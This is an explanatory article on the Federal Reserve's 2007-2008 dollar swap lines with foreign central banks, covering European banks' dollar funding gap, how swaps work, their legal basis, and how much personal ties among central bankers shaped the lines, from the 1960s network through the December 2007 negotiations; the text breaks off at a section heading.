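# Central bank swap lines and personal ties among central bankers in the 2008 crisis

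## How a dollar swap line works and why foreign banks needed dollars

In a central bank swap line, one central bank agrees to lend its currency to another in exchange for the borrower's currency, and the two agree to reverse the exchange later at the same exchange rate. Between December 2007 and October 2008, as a financial crisis spread from the American mortgage market, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) agreed to supply dollars this way to fourteen foreign central banks and turned down several others. Many of the officials involved had known each other for years, and some credit those ties for the speed of the response. How much did the ties add to what shared interest, legal authority and the pressure of events would have produced anyway? And what, if anything, can the episode teach governments that may have to coordinate in a crisis caused by artificial intelligence?

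Shared interest is the easiest of these to measure, and it starts with the balance sheets of European banks.

### The dollar shortage

By 2007 European banks held trillions in dollar assets, although their own central banks do not issue dollars. They had lent dollars to companies and hedge funds and bought American mortgage-backed securities, which had high credit ratings and seemed to pay well for the risk. Two economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that central banks own and where their governors regularly meet, later worked out how the banks had funded these assets. Their paper, *The US dollar shortage in global banking* (McGuire and von Peter, 2009), reports that the foreign claims of banks reporting to the BIS grew from $11 trillion at the end of 2000 to $31 trillion by mid-2007. The growth was steepest in Europe, where Swiss banks' foreign claims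 rose from roughly five times Swiss GDP to as much as eight times.

An American bank can pay for dollar assets largely with its customers' deposits. A German or Swiss bank has few dollar depositors (Fleming and Klagge 2010, *The Federal Reserve's Foreign Exchange Swap Lines*), so it has to get dollars elsewhere. It can borrow them from other banks, from money market funds (which put savers' cash into short-term debt) or from central banks that keep their reserves on deposit. It can also borrow at home in its own currency and trade the proceeds for dollars in a foreign exchange swap, a private contract in which two parties exchange currencies today and agree to exchange them back later at a fixed rate. British banks relied heavily on this second method.

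The swap protects the bank against exchange rate changes, but the bank still has to find dollars again when the contract ends. Contracts of less than seven days made up 78% of turnover in this market, so a bank that paid for a mortgage security this way might have to replace its funding every week for years.

In a longer study, McGuire and von Peter (2009), in *The US dollar shortage in global banking and the international policy response*, turned this exposure into a measure they called the funding gap. Let A stand for a bank's dollar assets, L for the dollars it has borrowed outright and S for the dollars it obtains through foreign exchange swaps. If the bank takes no exchange-rate risk, then A = L + S. Let A_LT and L_LT stand for the long-term parts of its assets and its borrowing. The bank's short-term funding is (L − L_LT) + S, which equals A − L_LT. To repay it, the bank can use those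 assets that will soon turn into cash, A − A_LT. What remains is the gap:

(A − L_LT) − (A − A_LT) = A_LT − L_LT

The gap is the bank's long-term dollar assets minus its long-term dollar funding. The bank must cover this amount with short-term funding that it keeps renewing until its investments mature.

Nobody had good data on maturities, so the two economists treated banks' dealings with non-banks as long-term and their dealings with other banks as short-term. On that assumption, the major European banks had a dollar funding gap of at least $1.0–1.2 trillion in mid-2007. They filled it with about $432 billion from other banks, $386 billion from central banks and $315 billion from foreign exchange swaps. European banks also owed roughly $1 trillion to money market funds, and if that debt counts as short-term, the gap rises to $2.0–2.2 trillion. If all debt to non-banks counts as short-term,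 it reaches $6.5 trillion. The middle estimate is probably the most realistic, because the money market funds did pull out in September 2008.

The breakdown is less certain than the total. In March 2009, McGuire and von Peter put the lower bound at $1.1–1.3 trillion, only slightly above their later October figure, but they attributed $800 billion to foreign exchange swaps, more than twice their October estimate.

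The funding began to fail on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas said it could not value three of its funds and would stop investors from withdrawing money. Banks began to worry about one another's exposure to American subprime mortgages and held on to their cash. According to Fleming and Klagge, market participants reported little or no lending between banks for longer than overnight. The usual measure of this stress is the LIBOR-OIS spread, the gap between the rate at which banks lend to each other for a term and the expected overnight rate. It rose sharply that August and stayed high until the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, when it jumped to unprecedented levels.

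Banks also needed more dollars than before. Many had promised to support structured investment vehicles, which held long-term assets funded by short-term debt and were usually kept off the banks' balance sheets. When investors stopped buying that debt, the banks had to provide the promised support.

Other lenders withdrew as the crisis went on. Central banks cut their deposits with commercial banks by $257 billion between mid-2007 and the end of 2008, in some cases to help their own countries' banks. Selling assets was a poor alternative to borrowing because buyers had disappeared and a sale meant a large loss. European banks' dollar claims rose by about $248 billion in the first year of the crisis, according to McGuire and von Peter, partly because customers drew on credit lines the banks had already promised. The banks had to keep funding their assets with increasingly short-term loans.

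### Why the European Central Bank could not supply the dollars itself

In an ordinary panic, the central bank acts as lender of last resort, lending to solvent banks when nobody else will. It cannot run out of its own currency. The European Central Bank (ECB) creates new euros when it lends, by crediting a commercial bank's account at the ECB, but it cannot create dollars. Awrey argues in *Brother, Can You Spare a Dollar?* that the classic rules of crisis lending depend on the central bank issuing the same currency its banks owe. That condition fails in the Eurodollar market, where banks outside the United States take on dollar debts.

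The ECB had two other ways to get dollars, but neither would have helped much. It could have spent its reserves, but in mid-2007 the euro area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom together held only $294 billion of foreign currency reserves, against a gap of at least $1 trillion. By late October 2008 the ECB alone had borrowed $280 billion from the Fed, according to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee October 28-29, 2008 Presentation Materials*. The ECB could also have sold euros for dollars on the open market, but it would have been competing with the banks it was trying to help, and Fleming and Klagge think it would have crowded some of them out.

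The Fed had its own reasons to care about foreign banks' dollar shortages. The main one, according to Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?*, is that foreign banks that cannot borrow dollars may have to sell off dollar assets, which can push up dollar interest rates, including for Americans.

### A swap, step by step

Suppose the ECB draws $10 billion for 28 days when one euro costs $1.25, an exchange rate invented for this example. The example follows the procedure described in Fleming and Klagge and in the Federal Reserve's *Central bank liquidity swaps*.

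1. The ECB sells €8 billion to the Fed for $10 billion, at that day's market rate. The dollars go into the ECB's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the euros go into an account that the Fed has at the ECB. At the same time the two sign a binding agreement to reverse the trade in 28 days, again at $1.25.
2. The ECB offers the dollars to commercial banks in the euro area and decides which banks may take part and what collateral they must pledge. The ECB's *Measures designed to address elevated pressures in short-term funding markets* (2007) announced the first two operations of this kind, for 28 and 35 days, against the same collateral the ECB accepted in its other lending.
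3. After 28 days the commercial banks repay the ECB with interest. In the early months the ECB charged the rate that had cleared the latest Term Auction Facility (TAF) auction. The TAF was the Fed's programme of auctioning roughly one-month loans to banks in the United States, and the Fed launched it together with the first swap lines. The first auction cleared at 4.65%. On $10 billion for 28 days, that comes to about $36 million.
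4. The ECB pays the Fed $10 billion plus the $36 million it has earned, and gets its €8 billion back. The Fed pays no interest on the euros. In return for that it leaves them idle at the ECB, since investing them in the market could have complicated the ECB's control of its own money supply.

If the euro falls to $1.00 during the 28 days, the Fed's €8 billion would be worth only $8 billion on the market, but the Fed still collects $10 billion because the two sides fixed the return rate at the start. If the euro rises to $1.50, the Fed returns euros worth $12 billion and still gets $10 billion. Changes in the exchange rate make no difference to either central bank as long as both keep to the agreement.

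If a commercial bank fails, the ECB bears any loss. Suppose a bank that borrowed $1 billion goes under. The Fed has no contract with that bank, and the ECB still owes the Fed the full $10 billion. If the ECB sells the bank's collateral for €700 million, it recovers $875 million at the original exchange rate of $1.25 per euro and loses $125 million. If the euro has fallen to $1.00, it recovers $700 million and loses $300 million. The ECB therefore carries exchange-rate risk only when a borrower defaults and euro collateral has to cover a dollar debt.

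The Fed's own risk is that the foreign central bank fails to repay the dollars. The Fed would then be left with €8 billion at whatever the market price was. This risk was remote with the ECB, but it is more serious when a country's currency might collapse in the same crisis that makes its banks need dollars.

### Why the Fed lent to central banks

The Fed was already lending to some foreign banks directly. Their American branches could bid in the TAF auctions, and foreign banks eventually received 58% of the money lent through them. Awrey notes that eighteen of the twenty-five largest borrowers were European. But only banks with an office and suitable collateral in the United States could bid, and many foreign banks kept their collateral at home.

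The swap lines reached those other banks and left the lending decisions to authorities better placed to make them. Before lending to a bank in Frankfurt or Zurich, a lender of last resort has to judge whether the bank is solvent and what its collateral is worth. European authorities, not the Fed, supervised these banks. As McGuire and von Peter point out, the Fed took no credit risk on the final borrowers and left the monitoring to national authorities. They add that the Fed could create as many dollars as the lines required, whereas an international lender works with a limited fund. The Fed at first offset the loans by reducing its holdings of Treasury securities, and later let its balance sheet grow. The swaps peaked in December 2008 at more than $580 billion, over a quarter of the Fed's total assets.

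Delegating the lending to foreign central banks exposed the Fed to political criticism. In July 2009 Representative Alan Grayson asked the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, which foreign institutions had received the money. Bernanke replied that he did not know, and the terms of the lines did not require him to.

Researchers also disagree about moral hazard, the risk that the prospect of rescue encourages reckless behaviour. It can arise when a lender knows too little about its borrowers. McGuire and von Peter thought the swap lines did not worsen this problem, because national authorities, who were closer to the supervision of the banks, did the monitoring. Awrey argues, however, that the lines amount to large-scale public insurance for foreign-currency borrowing, with too little to restrain the banks that benefit. Both views can be right, because national authorities may be well placed to judge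 each loan. Their banks may still borrow more dollars in the next boom if they expect the Fed to support them.

### Legal authority and the fourteen lines

The Fed's power to open a swap line comes from section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act, which covers open market operations (the Fed's buying and selling in financial markets). Legally, the Fed buys foreign currency in a swap and agrees to sell it back, though economists tend to describe the swap as a loan with the foreign currency as collateral.

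The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, must authorise any swap line. When the Federal Reserve (2007) announced its measures of 12 December, it noted that its Board of Governors had approved the TAF and the FOMC had approved the swap lines. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York runs the lines. The FOMC has at most twelve voting members, and in September 2008 it delegated part of its power to authorise swap lines to the three senior officials on its Foreign Currency Subcommittee. A foreign central bank that wanted dollars therefore had to persuade very few people.

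The Fed had used the same legal form before. It kept swap lines with several central banks from the 1960s until 1998, mostly to intervene in currency markets. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it opened lines for thirty days to keep markets working. The lines of 2007 had a similar purpose but lasted far longer. The Fed first set them up for six months, then extended them repeatedly until they ended on 1 February 2010.

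The swap lines also grew much larger. The ECB's line started at $20 billion, rose to $30 billion with the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008) of 11 March, and reached $55 billion in a Federal Reserve (2008) release of 30 July. Three days after Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve (2008) doubled the ECB's line to $110 billion and added lines for the central banks of Japan, Britain and Canada. Australia and three Scandinavian central banks joined on 24 September, when the Federal Reserve (2008) brought the total for all the lines to $277 billion. By 29 September the Federal Reserve (2008) had raised the total to $620 billion, citing a "structural dollar funding shortfall" outside the United States.

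In mid-October 2008, the Federal Reserve removed the limits on its swap lines with the central banks that needed the most dollars. It promised the ECB, the Bank of England and the Swiss National Bank as many dollars as their banks asked for (Federal Reserve, 2008), and made the same promise to the Bank of Japan a day later (Federal Reserve, *FOMC authorizes an increase*, 2008).

The Federal Reserve announced the last five swap lines in late October 2008. New Zealand's came on the 28th (Federal Reserve, 2008), and those of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore came on the 29th (Federal Reserve, 2008). Brookings wrongly dates the Brazilian and Singaporean lines to December 2007. The committee's resolution, reproduced in Mosler Economics' *FOMC minutes on swap lines* (2008), says that drawings on the four lines of 29 October "require approval". The press release omitted this condition.

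| Central bank | Opened | First size | Later size (2008) | Restrictions announced, besides size and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | 12 Dec 2007 | $20bn | $240bn (29 Sep); no cap (13 Oct) | None |
| Swiss National Bank | 12 Dec 2007 | $4bn | $60bn (29 Sep); no cap (13 Oct) | None |
| Bank of England | 18 Sep 2008 | $40bn | $80bn (29 Sep); no cap (13 Oct) | None |
| Bank of Japan | 18 Sep 2008 | $60bn | $120bn (29 Sep); no cap (14 Oct) | None |
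| Bank of Canada | 18 Sep 2008 | $10bn | $30bn (29 Sep) | None |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | 24 Sep 2008 | $10bn | $30bn (29 Sep) | None |
| Sveriges Riksbank (Sweden) | 24 Sep 2008 | $10bn | $30bn (29 Sep) | None |
| Danmarks Nationalbank | 24 Sep 2008 | $5bn | $15bn (29 Sep) | None |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 24 Sep 2008 | $5bn | $15bn (29 Sep) | None |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 28 Oct 2008 | $15bn | Unchanged | None |
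| Banco Central do Brasil | 29 Oct 2008 | $30bn | Unchanged | Drawings require approval |
| Banco de México | 29 Oct 2008 | $30bn | Unchanged | Drawings require approval |
| Bank of Korea | 29 Oct 2008 | $30bn | Unchanged | Drawings require approval |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | 29 Oct 2008 | $30bn | Unchanged | Drawings require approval |

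## What contact central bankers had before 2007, in Basel and elsewhere

Because so few people had to agree to a swap line, it matters whether they knew and trusted each other. For *This Time It's Personal* (2022), the political scientist Aditi Sahasrabuddhe interviewed twenty current and former central bankers between 2018 and 2020, including Bernanke, Jean-Claude Trichet (president of the ECB during the crisis), Mervyn King (governor of the Bank of England) and Masaaki Shirakawa (governor of the Bank of Japan from 2008). She argues that trust between particular officials, which she calls interpersonal trust, made the lines possible. She also admits that memories fade, that officials may exaggerate their own part, and that most of the people she spoke to came from countries that had received a line. The interviews are better evidence of who knew whom than of how those relationships affected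 the swap lines.

### The Basel meetings

The BIS hosts the governors and other senior officials of its member central banks every two months, usually in Basel. In the 1960s they came every month.

Each visit includes several meetings of different sizes. According to the BIS's *Bimonthly meetings*, the All Governors' Meeting brings together the heads of all 63 member central banks. The smaller Global Economy Meeting has 30 governors, from economies that produce about four fifths of the world's output. They discuss the economy and financial risks, and guide three committees of central bank officials. The 18-member Economic Consultative Committee supports their work, according to Markets Media.

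These numbers are recent, and the circle was probably tighter in 2007. The historian Catherine Schenk (2020), in *Central bank cooperation and US dollar liquidity*, dates the widening of the BIS's governance to 2010 and describes entrenched resistance to it among past governors. But the Global Economy Meeting was already running during the crisis, and Bernanke told Sahasrabuddhe that governors spoke freely there about what was happening in the markets.

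He thought the same of the dinners. Governors attend by invitation and talk in confidence. Several of Sahasrabuddhe's interviewees believed the strongest ties formed there, and some added that the regular guests grew closer to each other than to those who often remained outsiders. Karl Otto Pöhl, a former president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, thought close friendships were the real strength of the BIS, more than its money.

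Deputies and market staff had their own committees. The Markets Committee goes back to 1961, when the central banks of ten rich countries agreed to hold the market price of gold at its official level. Their foreign exchange managers came to Basel regularly for that operation and also discussed currency markets in general. Canada and Japan joined in 1964 because they had swap lines with the Fed, and members discussed the swap lines at these meetings.

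The same discussions eventually led the governors to set up another committee to watch the Eurodollar market. It later became the Committee on the Global Financial System, which now meets during four of the governors' gatherings each year and reports to the Global Economy Meeting, according to the BIS's *CGFS*. Central bankers had therefore been discussing the Eurodollar market together for decades when banks outside the United States ran short of dollars in 2007.

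Politicians were absent from Basel, which central bankers valued. Until 1960 the Fed had stayed away too.

### Who knew whom

The central bankers in office in 2007 and 2008 had already met in Basel and elsewhere. Sahasrabuddhe traces several of their relationships in *Bankers' Trust*. The table follows the book's chapter on the crisis, *This Time Is Different?* (Sahasrabuddhe 2025).

| Officials | How they knew each other | Where the tie came from |
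|---|---|---|
| Bernanke and King | Shared an office suite at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1980s; had a reunion lunch soon after Bernanke became Fed chairman | University |
| King and Trichet | Met at Cambridge decades earlier, when Trichet was there to study the British tax system | University |
| Bernanke and Trichet | Met in New York during a meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) | IMF |
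| Bernanke and Guillermo Ortiz, governor of the Bank of Mexico | Bernanke sought to build a relationship during an IMF meeting in New York, when he first became chairman | IMF |
| Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chairman, and Paul Tucker of the Bank of England | Became friends largely through meetings in Basel | Basel |
| King and Roger Ferguson, Kohn's predecessor at the Fed | Close enough by September 2001 to arrange a swap line | Unclear |
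| Shirakawa | Ran the Bank of Japan's operations in the Americas from New York | Earlier job |

Only Kohn and Tucker's friendship clearly began in Basel, so there is little evidence that the BIS created these relationships. Its meetings may still have helped maintain friendships that began elsewhere, such as in graduate school, and recent contact would have made those friendships more useful in a crisis. Bernanke, King, Shirakawa, Trichet and Charlie Bean, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, all credited institutions such as the BIS with building trust between central bankers.

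Central bankers also formed ties on ordinary visits. When King joined the Bank of England full-time in 1991, Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, came to London and asked to have dinner with him, as King recalls in Conversable Economist's *Interview with Mervyn King* (2026). Volcker's one-word advice to King was "mystique".

Some of these ties came about by chance, as when Bernanke and King worked in the same offices twenty years before the crisis. Bernanke also sought them deliberately. He told Sahasrabuddhe that one of his early priorities as chairman was to get on good terms with policymakers abroad.

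Shirakawa's tie is the weakest in the table. He had worked in central banking for decades, but he was a professor at Kyoto University before becoming governor. His having worked in New York also does not show that he knew the people who ran the Fed in 2008.

King and Bernanke disagreed about how serious the crisis was and what to do about it, even though both had been academic economists and they had known each other since the 1980s.

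### Acquaintance, information and contracts

Years of meetings can leave officials with several useful things, and the word "trust" tends to blur them together.

An official who knows the person proposing a swap well can judge faster whether that person has a hidden motive, has the authority to carry out the swap, and understands the main issues. William Allen (2026), in *Bankers' Trust*, a review of Sahasrabuddhe's book, distinguishes these negotiating risks from the swap's financial risk, which has little to do with the personalities of the people who arrange it.

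Central bankers also learned about markets and other central banks' plans at meetings. People can share such information without especially liking each other, and it doesn't always lead to joint action. In 1974, after trouble at several international banks, the governors in Basel asked a new committee of bank supervisors to build an early warning system for crises that cross borders. Its chairman, George Blunden of the Bank of England, rejected the idea at the first meeting. According to Schenk, the committee settled for sharing good practice and confidential knowledge, which its members called gossip. It could not work out who should be lender of last resort to international banks that did business in dollars.

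Contact can also produce a legal template, a written agreement that later officials can reuse even if they never met the people who drafted it. The agreement can stay on file for decades, so it can outlast personal ties, which are lost when either person leaves office. The Fed had set up swap lines in a hurry on two earlier occasions, which left behind different amounts of personal acquaintance and reusable legal text.

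### Charles Coombs and the first swap network

In the early 1960s most rich countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to give foreign central banks gold for their dollars at $35 an ounce. European central banks held a lot of dollars. If too many of these banks asked for gold at once, American gold reserves would run dangerously low.

Charles Coombs, who ran the foreign department of the New York Fed, first went to a Basel meeting in 1960 and soon became a regular. *Springtime for Bretton Woods?*, another chapter of Sahasrabuddhe's book (2025), gives the fullest account of his friendships there and relies heavily on his memoir. Coombs spent an evening drinking beer by the fire at the home of Johannes Tüngeler, who ran foreign operations at the Bundesbank, and wrote that he had trusted no other central banker more. He stayed in touch with Max Iklé of the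 Swiss National Bank through long conversations at Iklé's home. He dedicated the memoir to Guido Carli, the governor of the Bank of Italy.

Coombs took no part in the first large rescue in Basel. In March 1961 Germany raised the value of the mark, and speculators moved money out of sterling. Over breakfast in Basel, Iklé offered the Bank of England a three-month credit of $310 million. Roy Bridge, who managed the Bank's currency operations, turned it down. His governor, Cameron Cobbold, liked the idea more and spent the weekend collecting credits from other central banks, which brought the package to about $1 billion.

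Coombs got his own version the following January, in the Paris apartment of Julien-Pierre Koszul, who managed foreign business at the Bank of France. Koszul suggested a three-month swap of francs for dollars that either side could use, and they agreed on $50 million each way. By the end of 1962 Coombs had arranged similar lines with seven European central banks, the Bank of Canada, the Bank of Japan and the BIS. By 1971 the network covered fourteen central banks and the BIS, with lines totalling $11.7 billion.

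Schenk's archival research makes the origins of the swap lines look less like an informal arrangement among friends. She found that Coombs toured European capitals in the spring of 1962 to promote his idea to central bankers who could not see the point of standing lines. They worried that the Fed would use the borrowed money to work against their own operations in the currency markets. Maurice Parsons of the Bank of England would have rejected the swap if it were only a currency operation, but he thought it had symbolic value. Coombs himself was vague about its purpose, and one of the three aims he agreed with the Bank in effect covered anything else both sides might later want.

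Sahasrabuddhe uses the British negotiations to show what happens when trust is missing. Bridge wrote that he did not yet trust Coombs, and he negotiated the first line down from a possible $300 million to $50 million. Iklé and Tüngeler then vouched for Coombs to Cobbold's successor, Lord Cromer, assuring him that the New York Fed had never acted in their currencies without telling them first. The line grew to $500 million in 1963.

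The vouching is good evidence that a reputation can spread through mutual acquaintances. The small first line is weaker evidence, because Coombs's first lines with France, Belgium and the Netherlands were also for $50 million, and the French one came from a conversation with a close friend. Bridge also objected on economic grounds, since he thought the swap would artificially inflate Britain's reserves. The governor of the Bank of France, Jacques Brunet, disliked the American plan on principle because it would let the United States avoid borrowing from the IMF. Allen thinks such scepticism was reasonable, because in his view American monetary policy did not fit a fixed gold price and swap lines could only postpone the consequences.

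Sahasrabuddhe and Allen also disagree about how Coombs won support in the United States. Sahasrabuddhe presents him as acting independently of the Federal Reserve Board and against the preferences of the FOMC. Allen replies that Coombs persuaded the Fed rather than circumventing it. Sahasrabuddhe's own narrative mostly supports Allen. When the New York Fed lacked the authority to sell marks for future delivery in 1961, Coombs asked the US Treasury, which authorised the sales. The Fed's chairman, William McChesney Martin, suggested a way to borrow Swiss francs through the Treasury. After Coombs reached informal understandings abroad, he still had to convince the FOMC, whose members found the scheme radical. His friends helped him arrive with a proposal that foreign central banks would accept, but he still needed the FOMC's approval.

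Later sterling crises showed both the value and the limits of personal ties. In November 1964 Cromer and Coombs used their contacts to raise $3 billion from eleven central banks. In 1967 Cromer's successor, Leslie O'Brien, failed to get similar support, and Britain devalued the pound. Sahasrabuddhe infers from this contrast that the change of governor mattered. It may have, but lenders were already becoming less willing to help under Cromer. In September 1965 France dropped out of a new package and other countries reduced their contributions.

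The network's closest parallel to the swap lines of 2007 began in November 1966, when Bridge told a committee meeting of foreign exchange managers in Basel that dollars would be scarcer that December than in any December they could remember. Coombs responded by activating a swap line between the Fed and the BIS. The BIS drew $200 million, added its own money and more from a swap with the Swiss National Bank, and deposited about $370 million with commercial banks. Other central bank operations brought the total to about $800 million. The BIS used the Fed's dollars in this way five times between 1966 and 1968. Schenk and Robert McCauley, formerly of the BIS, found that Eurodollar interest rates eased after the operations.

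The operations stopped when they no longer suited the United States. By 1969 the Fed was raising interest rates at home and did not want to make dollars cheaper abroad. In 1971 President Nixon ended the exchange of dollars for gold, and later that year he ruled out further drawings of dollars on the swap lines. The central bankers kept meeting in Basel throughout.

The Fed had also been choosy about its partners. The FOMC tried to draw up criteria for choosing them in 1967 and failed. In 1970 the Fed refused Ireland a swap line because it did not want to encourage other small states to apply. It closed most of the remaining lines in the 1990s, leaving only those with Canada and Mexico.

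### The lines of September 2001

The Basel meetings briefly made the Fed harder to run on 11 September 2001. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, was flying home from Basel when the United States closed its airspace, and his plane turned back to Zurich. William McDonough, the president of the New York Fed, had also attended the meetings. Neither could speak to Ferguson, the only Fed board member then available, until late that afternoon, according to William English's *The Federal Reserve's Response to the September 11 Terrorist Attacks* (2024).

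The attacks had damaged the buildings and telephone lines that New York's banks used to pay each other. The Fed lent freely to banks through its discount window, its usual facility for direct loans. The swap lines were meant for foreign banks that had too little collateral in the United States to borrow this way.

*United States*, a Yale New Bagehot case study by Jack French (2023), describes what followed. The Fed agreed to a $50 billion line for the ECB on 12 September. It raised the Bank of Canada's existing line from $2 billion to $10 billion on the 13th and opened a $30 billion line for the Bank of England on the 14th. Only the ECB borrowed. Its debt peaked at $19.5 billion, and it had repaid everything by 17 September.

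The BIS had meanwhile been working on another way to get dollars to Europe, by borrowing from American commercial banks and lending the money to central banks. The Fed also considered depositing dollars at the BIS for it to lend, which would have involved more steps and more parties than a direct swap. Ferguson later said officials had found this second plan too complicated.

King told Sahasrabuddhe that, as deputy governor of the Bank of England, he had arranged the British line with Ferguson on 12 and 13 September. The two were close, and King thought the lines of 2007 and 2008 came about in a similar way. He said that in a temporary emergency, an official who trusts his counterpart "can give the Fed a call".

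King's dates fit the public record, since the Bank of England's *Dollar Swap Facility* (2001) announced the line on 14 September. His friendship with Ferguson probably made the call easier, but it is harder to show that it changed the outcome. King was speaking in 2018, seventeen years later, and the Fed had a strong reason to help any major financial centre whose banks could not settle their dollar payments. The ECB had already received a larger line, which the friendship cannot explain. The Bank of England never drew on its line, so the arrangement was not tested under strain.

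The ECB's line is a more striking example of officials in New York and Frankfurt acting on each other's word. The ECB drew its first $5.4 billion on 12 September, but the written contract is dated the 13th, the day the Federal Reserve (2001) announced the line. The officials may have trusted each other personally, or they may simply have trusted the ECB to pay its debts.

That contract, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Dollar-Euro Swap Agreement* (2001), is five pages long. The Fed and the ECB reused most of its rules on exchange rates and interest in December 2007. The two sides agree the details of each swap by telephone and confirm them in writing. If one side fails to repay, the other can keep the currency it holds and set it against the debt. The FOMC, or someone it has authorised, must approve every drawing.

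By December 2007 Greenspan, McDonough and Ferguson had all left the Fed. King had been governor of the Bank of England since 2003. Kohn, who signed the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2001) as the committee's secretary that October, was now the Fed's vice chairman. A negotiator who had never met any of these officials could have worked from the contract.

The Fed had used its older network of swap lines to intervene in exchange rates. When Bernanke proposed reviving swap lines in December 2007, William Poole, the president of the St Louis Fed, objected that markets would expect the Fed to start intervening again.

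## The European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank, August to December 2007

The Fed and the ECB agreed on a swap line one day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but in 2007 they needed four months. Bernanke mentioned a line for Europe to the FOMC on 10 August, the day after BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from its funds, and the Fed announced lines for the ECB and the Swiss National Bank on 12 December.

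The Fed publishes transcripts of FOMC meetings after about five years, so readers can follow what Bernanke told his colleagues at each stage. The transcripts do not cover his private conversations with Trichet, so the ECB's side of the negotiation is harder to reconstruct.

### Stress in August, but no line

On the morning of 10 August, foreign banks were paying about 6% for overnight dollars in New York, while American banks were paying about 5.75% and the Fed's target was 5.25%. William Dudley, who managed the Fed's market operations, gave these figures on an emergency call (Federal Reserve, *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 10, 2007*, 2007). He said European banks were scrambling for money, partly because the European market for short-term company debt was doing badly. The New York Fed lent $19 billion that morning, and the rate for foreign banks fell to around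 5.5%.

At the end of the call, Bernanke named some steps the committee might consider if conditions got worse, but he did not ask for a decision. He listed a swap line for Europe first, ahead of cuts in the discount rate (the rate on the Fed's direct loans to banks) and in the Fed's main interest rate.

The Fed first tried lowering the discount rate. On 17 August it narrowed the gap between that rate and its federal funds target from one percentage point to half a point. In a statement the same day, the FOMC warned that the risks to growth had increased, but it did not mention a swap. Banks still borrowed little from the discount window.

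Officials abroad had not told the Fed much about the condition of their banks. On the 10 August call, Dennis Lockhart, president of the Atlanta Fed, asked whether any European or Japanese institutions were in serious trouble. Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, replied that he had no direct information. Foreign supervisors had not reported that any major bank was close to failing, but he warned that one might be. This was only the second day of the panic, and the supervisors may not have known either.

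### The September plan for joint auctions

Banks avoided the discount window because others might take borrowing there as a sign of trouble, which central bankers call stigma. Fed staff proposed auctioning the loans instead. A bank would bid on Monday, receive the money on Thursday and pay a rate that depended on the bidding. Kohn thought borrowing this way would look like ordinary management of a bank's debts, since a bank desperate for cash could not wait three days.

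At the FOMC's September meeting, Bernanke said the Fed had talked with the Europeans at various times about a swap, according to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 18, 2007* (2007). He said the idea of holding simultaneous auctions in the United States and Europe, with a swap supplying the dollars for the European ones, came up in conversations with Trichet. The Swiss National Bank was interested in joining.

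Staff had already worked out provisional amounts. The Fed would auction $20 billion a week for four weeks, while the ECB could draw $10 billion a week and the Swiss National Bank $5 billion. Over the four weeks, the three central banks would lend up to $140 billion.

European banks with American branches could bid on both sides of the Atlantic. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, asked why they needed to borrow from the Fed when the ECB knew more about their condition. Karen Johnson, a Fed economist, replied that excluding licensed American branches because they had foreign parents would be an enormous change in policy. The staff hoped that European banks would go to the ECB if it had dollars to lend.

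The plan lapsed mainly because markets improved. Bernanke said before the discussion that there would be no vote that day. Staff had started work some weeks earlier, when conditions were worse, and he now wanted to keep the plan in reserve. He promised to hold a videoconference and ask for the committee's approval before using it. Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor, feared that launching a new facility might interrupt the recovery.

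Committee members also had doubts about the auctions. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, thought they would subsidise weak banks and lead the others to expect similar help in future. Rosengren worried that five borrowers might take all the money, and that the public would see the auctions as a rescue for troubled institutions. Poole and Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, expected political trouble because few small banks could meet the minimum bid of $50 million.

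The swap met much less resistance. Lacker preferred it to the domestic auctions because the ECB would bear the credit risk, although he worried that the scheme might look like a disguised way of giving the ECB money. Fisher did not oppose a swap either, but he expected accusations that the Fed was bailing out Europeans. Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, would have approved lines for both central banks whether or not the Fed held auctions.

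The FOMC would probably have approved a swap by itself in September. Bernanke told members that the Fed could adopt either part of the plan without the other, and did not mention in that discussion that the ECB might object to a swap alone.

Geithner warned his colleagues not to take too long over their doubts, because markets could quickly become fragile again. They turned out to have eleven weeks. Conditions improved in late September and October and then worsened, according to the minutes of the Federal Reserve's December meeting.

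### The ECB's request in December

By early December the gap between term and overnight rates had passed its September peak. Some dealers had stopped quoting prices for the foreign exchange swaps that European banks used to obtain dollars. Borrowing over the two days around the end of the year cost about 11%.

The FOMC met by videoconference on the afternoon of 6 December. According to the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 6, 2007* (2007), Bernanke told members that the Fed had believed for some time that a swap with the ECB would help. The ECB would agree to one only as part of a broader operation, which was why it was willing to take part in the joint auctions.

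The Fed now planned to hold its auctions alone, for what Bernanke called "technical and optical reasons", and told other central banks of its plan. The ECB met that same day and replied that it would like a swap line even though it would not be part of the auction. Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis Fed, asked whether the ECB would want the line even if the Fed held no auctions. Bernanke answered that the ECB wanted it only if the auctions went ahead.

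The Fed had been keener on a swap than the ECB. European banks' shortage of dollars was worst early in the American day, and their bidding often pushed the overnight rate in New York above the Fed's target, so a swap would help the Fed control that rate. King's description of an official who trusts his counterpart and calls the Fed for help fits September 2001 better than the autumn of 2007.

Bernanke also used the ECB's condition in a debate within the Fed. Several regional Fed presidents liked the simpler option of cutting the discount rate again. Bernanke told them that the Fed's foreign partners had explicitly ruled out taking part if the Fed did only that, and that they seemed eager to join because of the auctions. Yellen, who did not expect the auctions to have large effects, counted international cooperation among the reasons to support them.

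### Why the ECB held back

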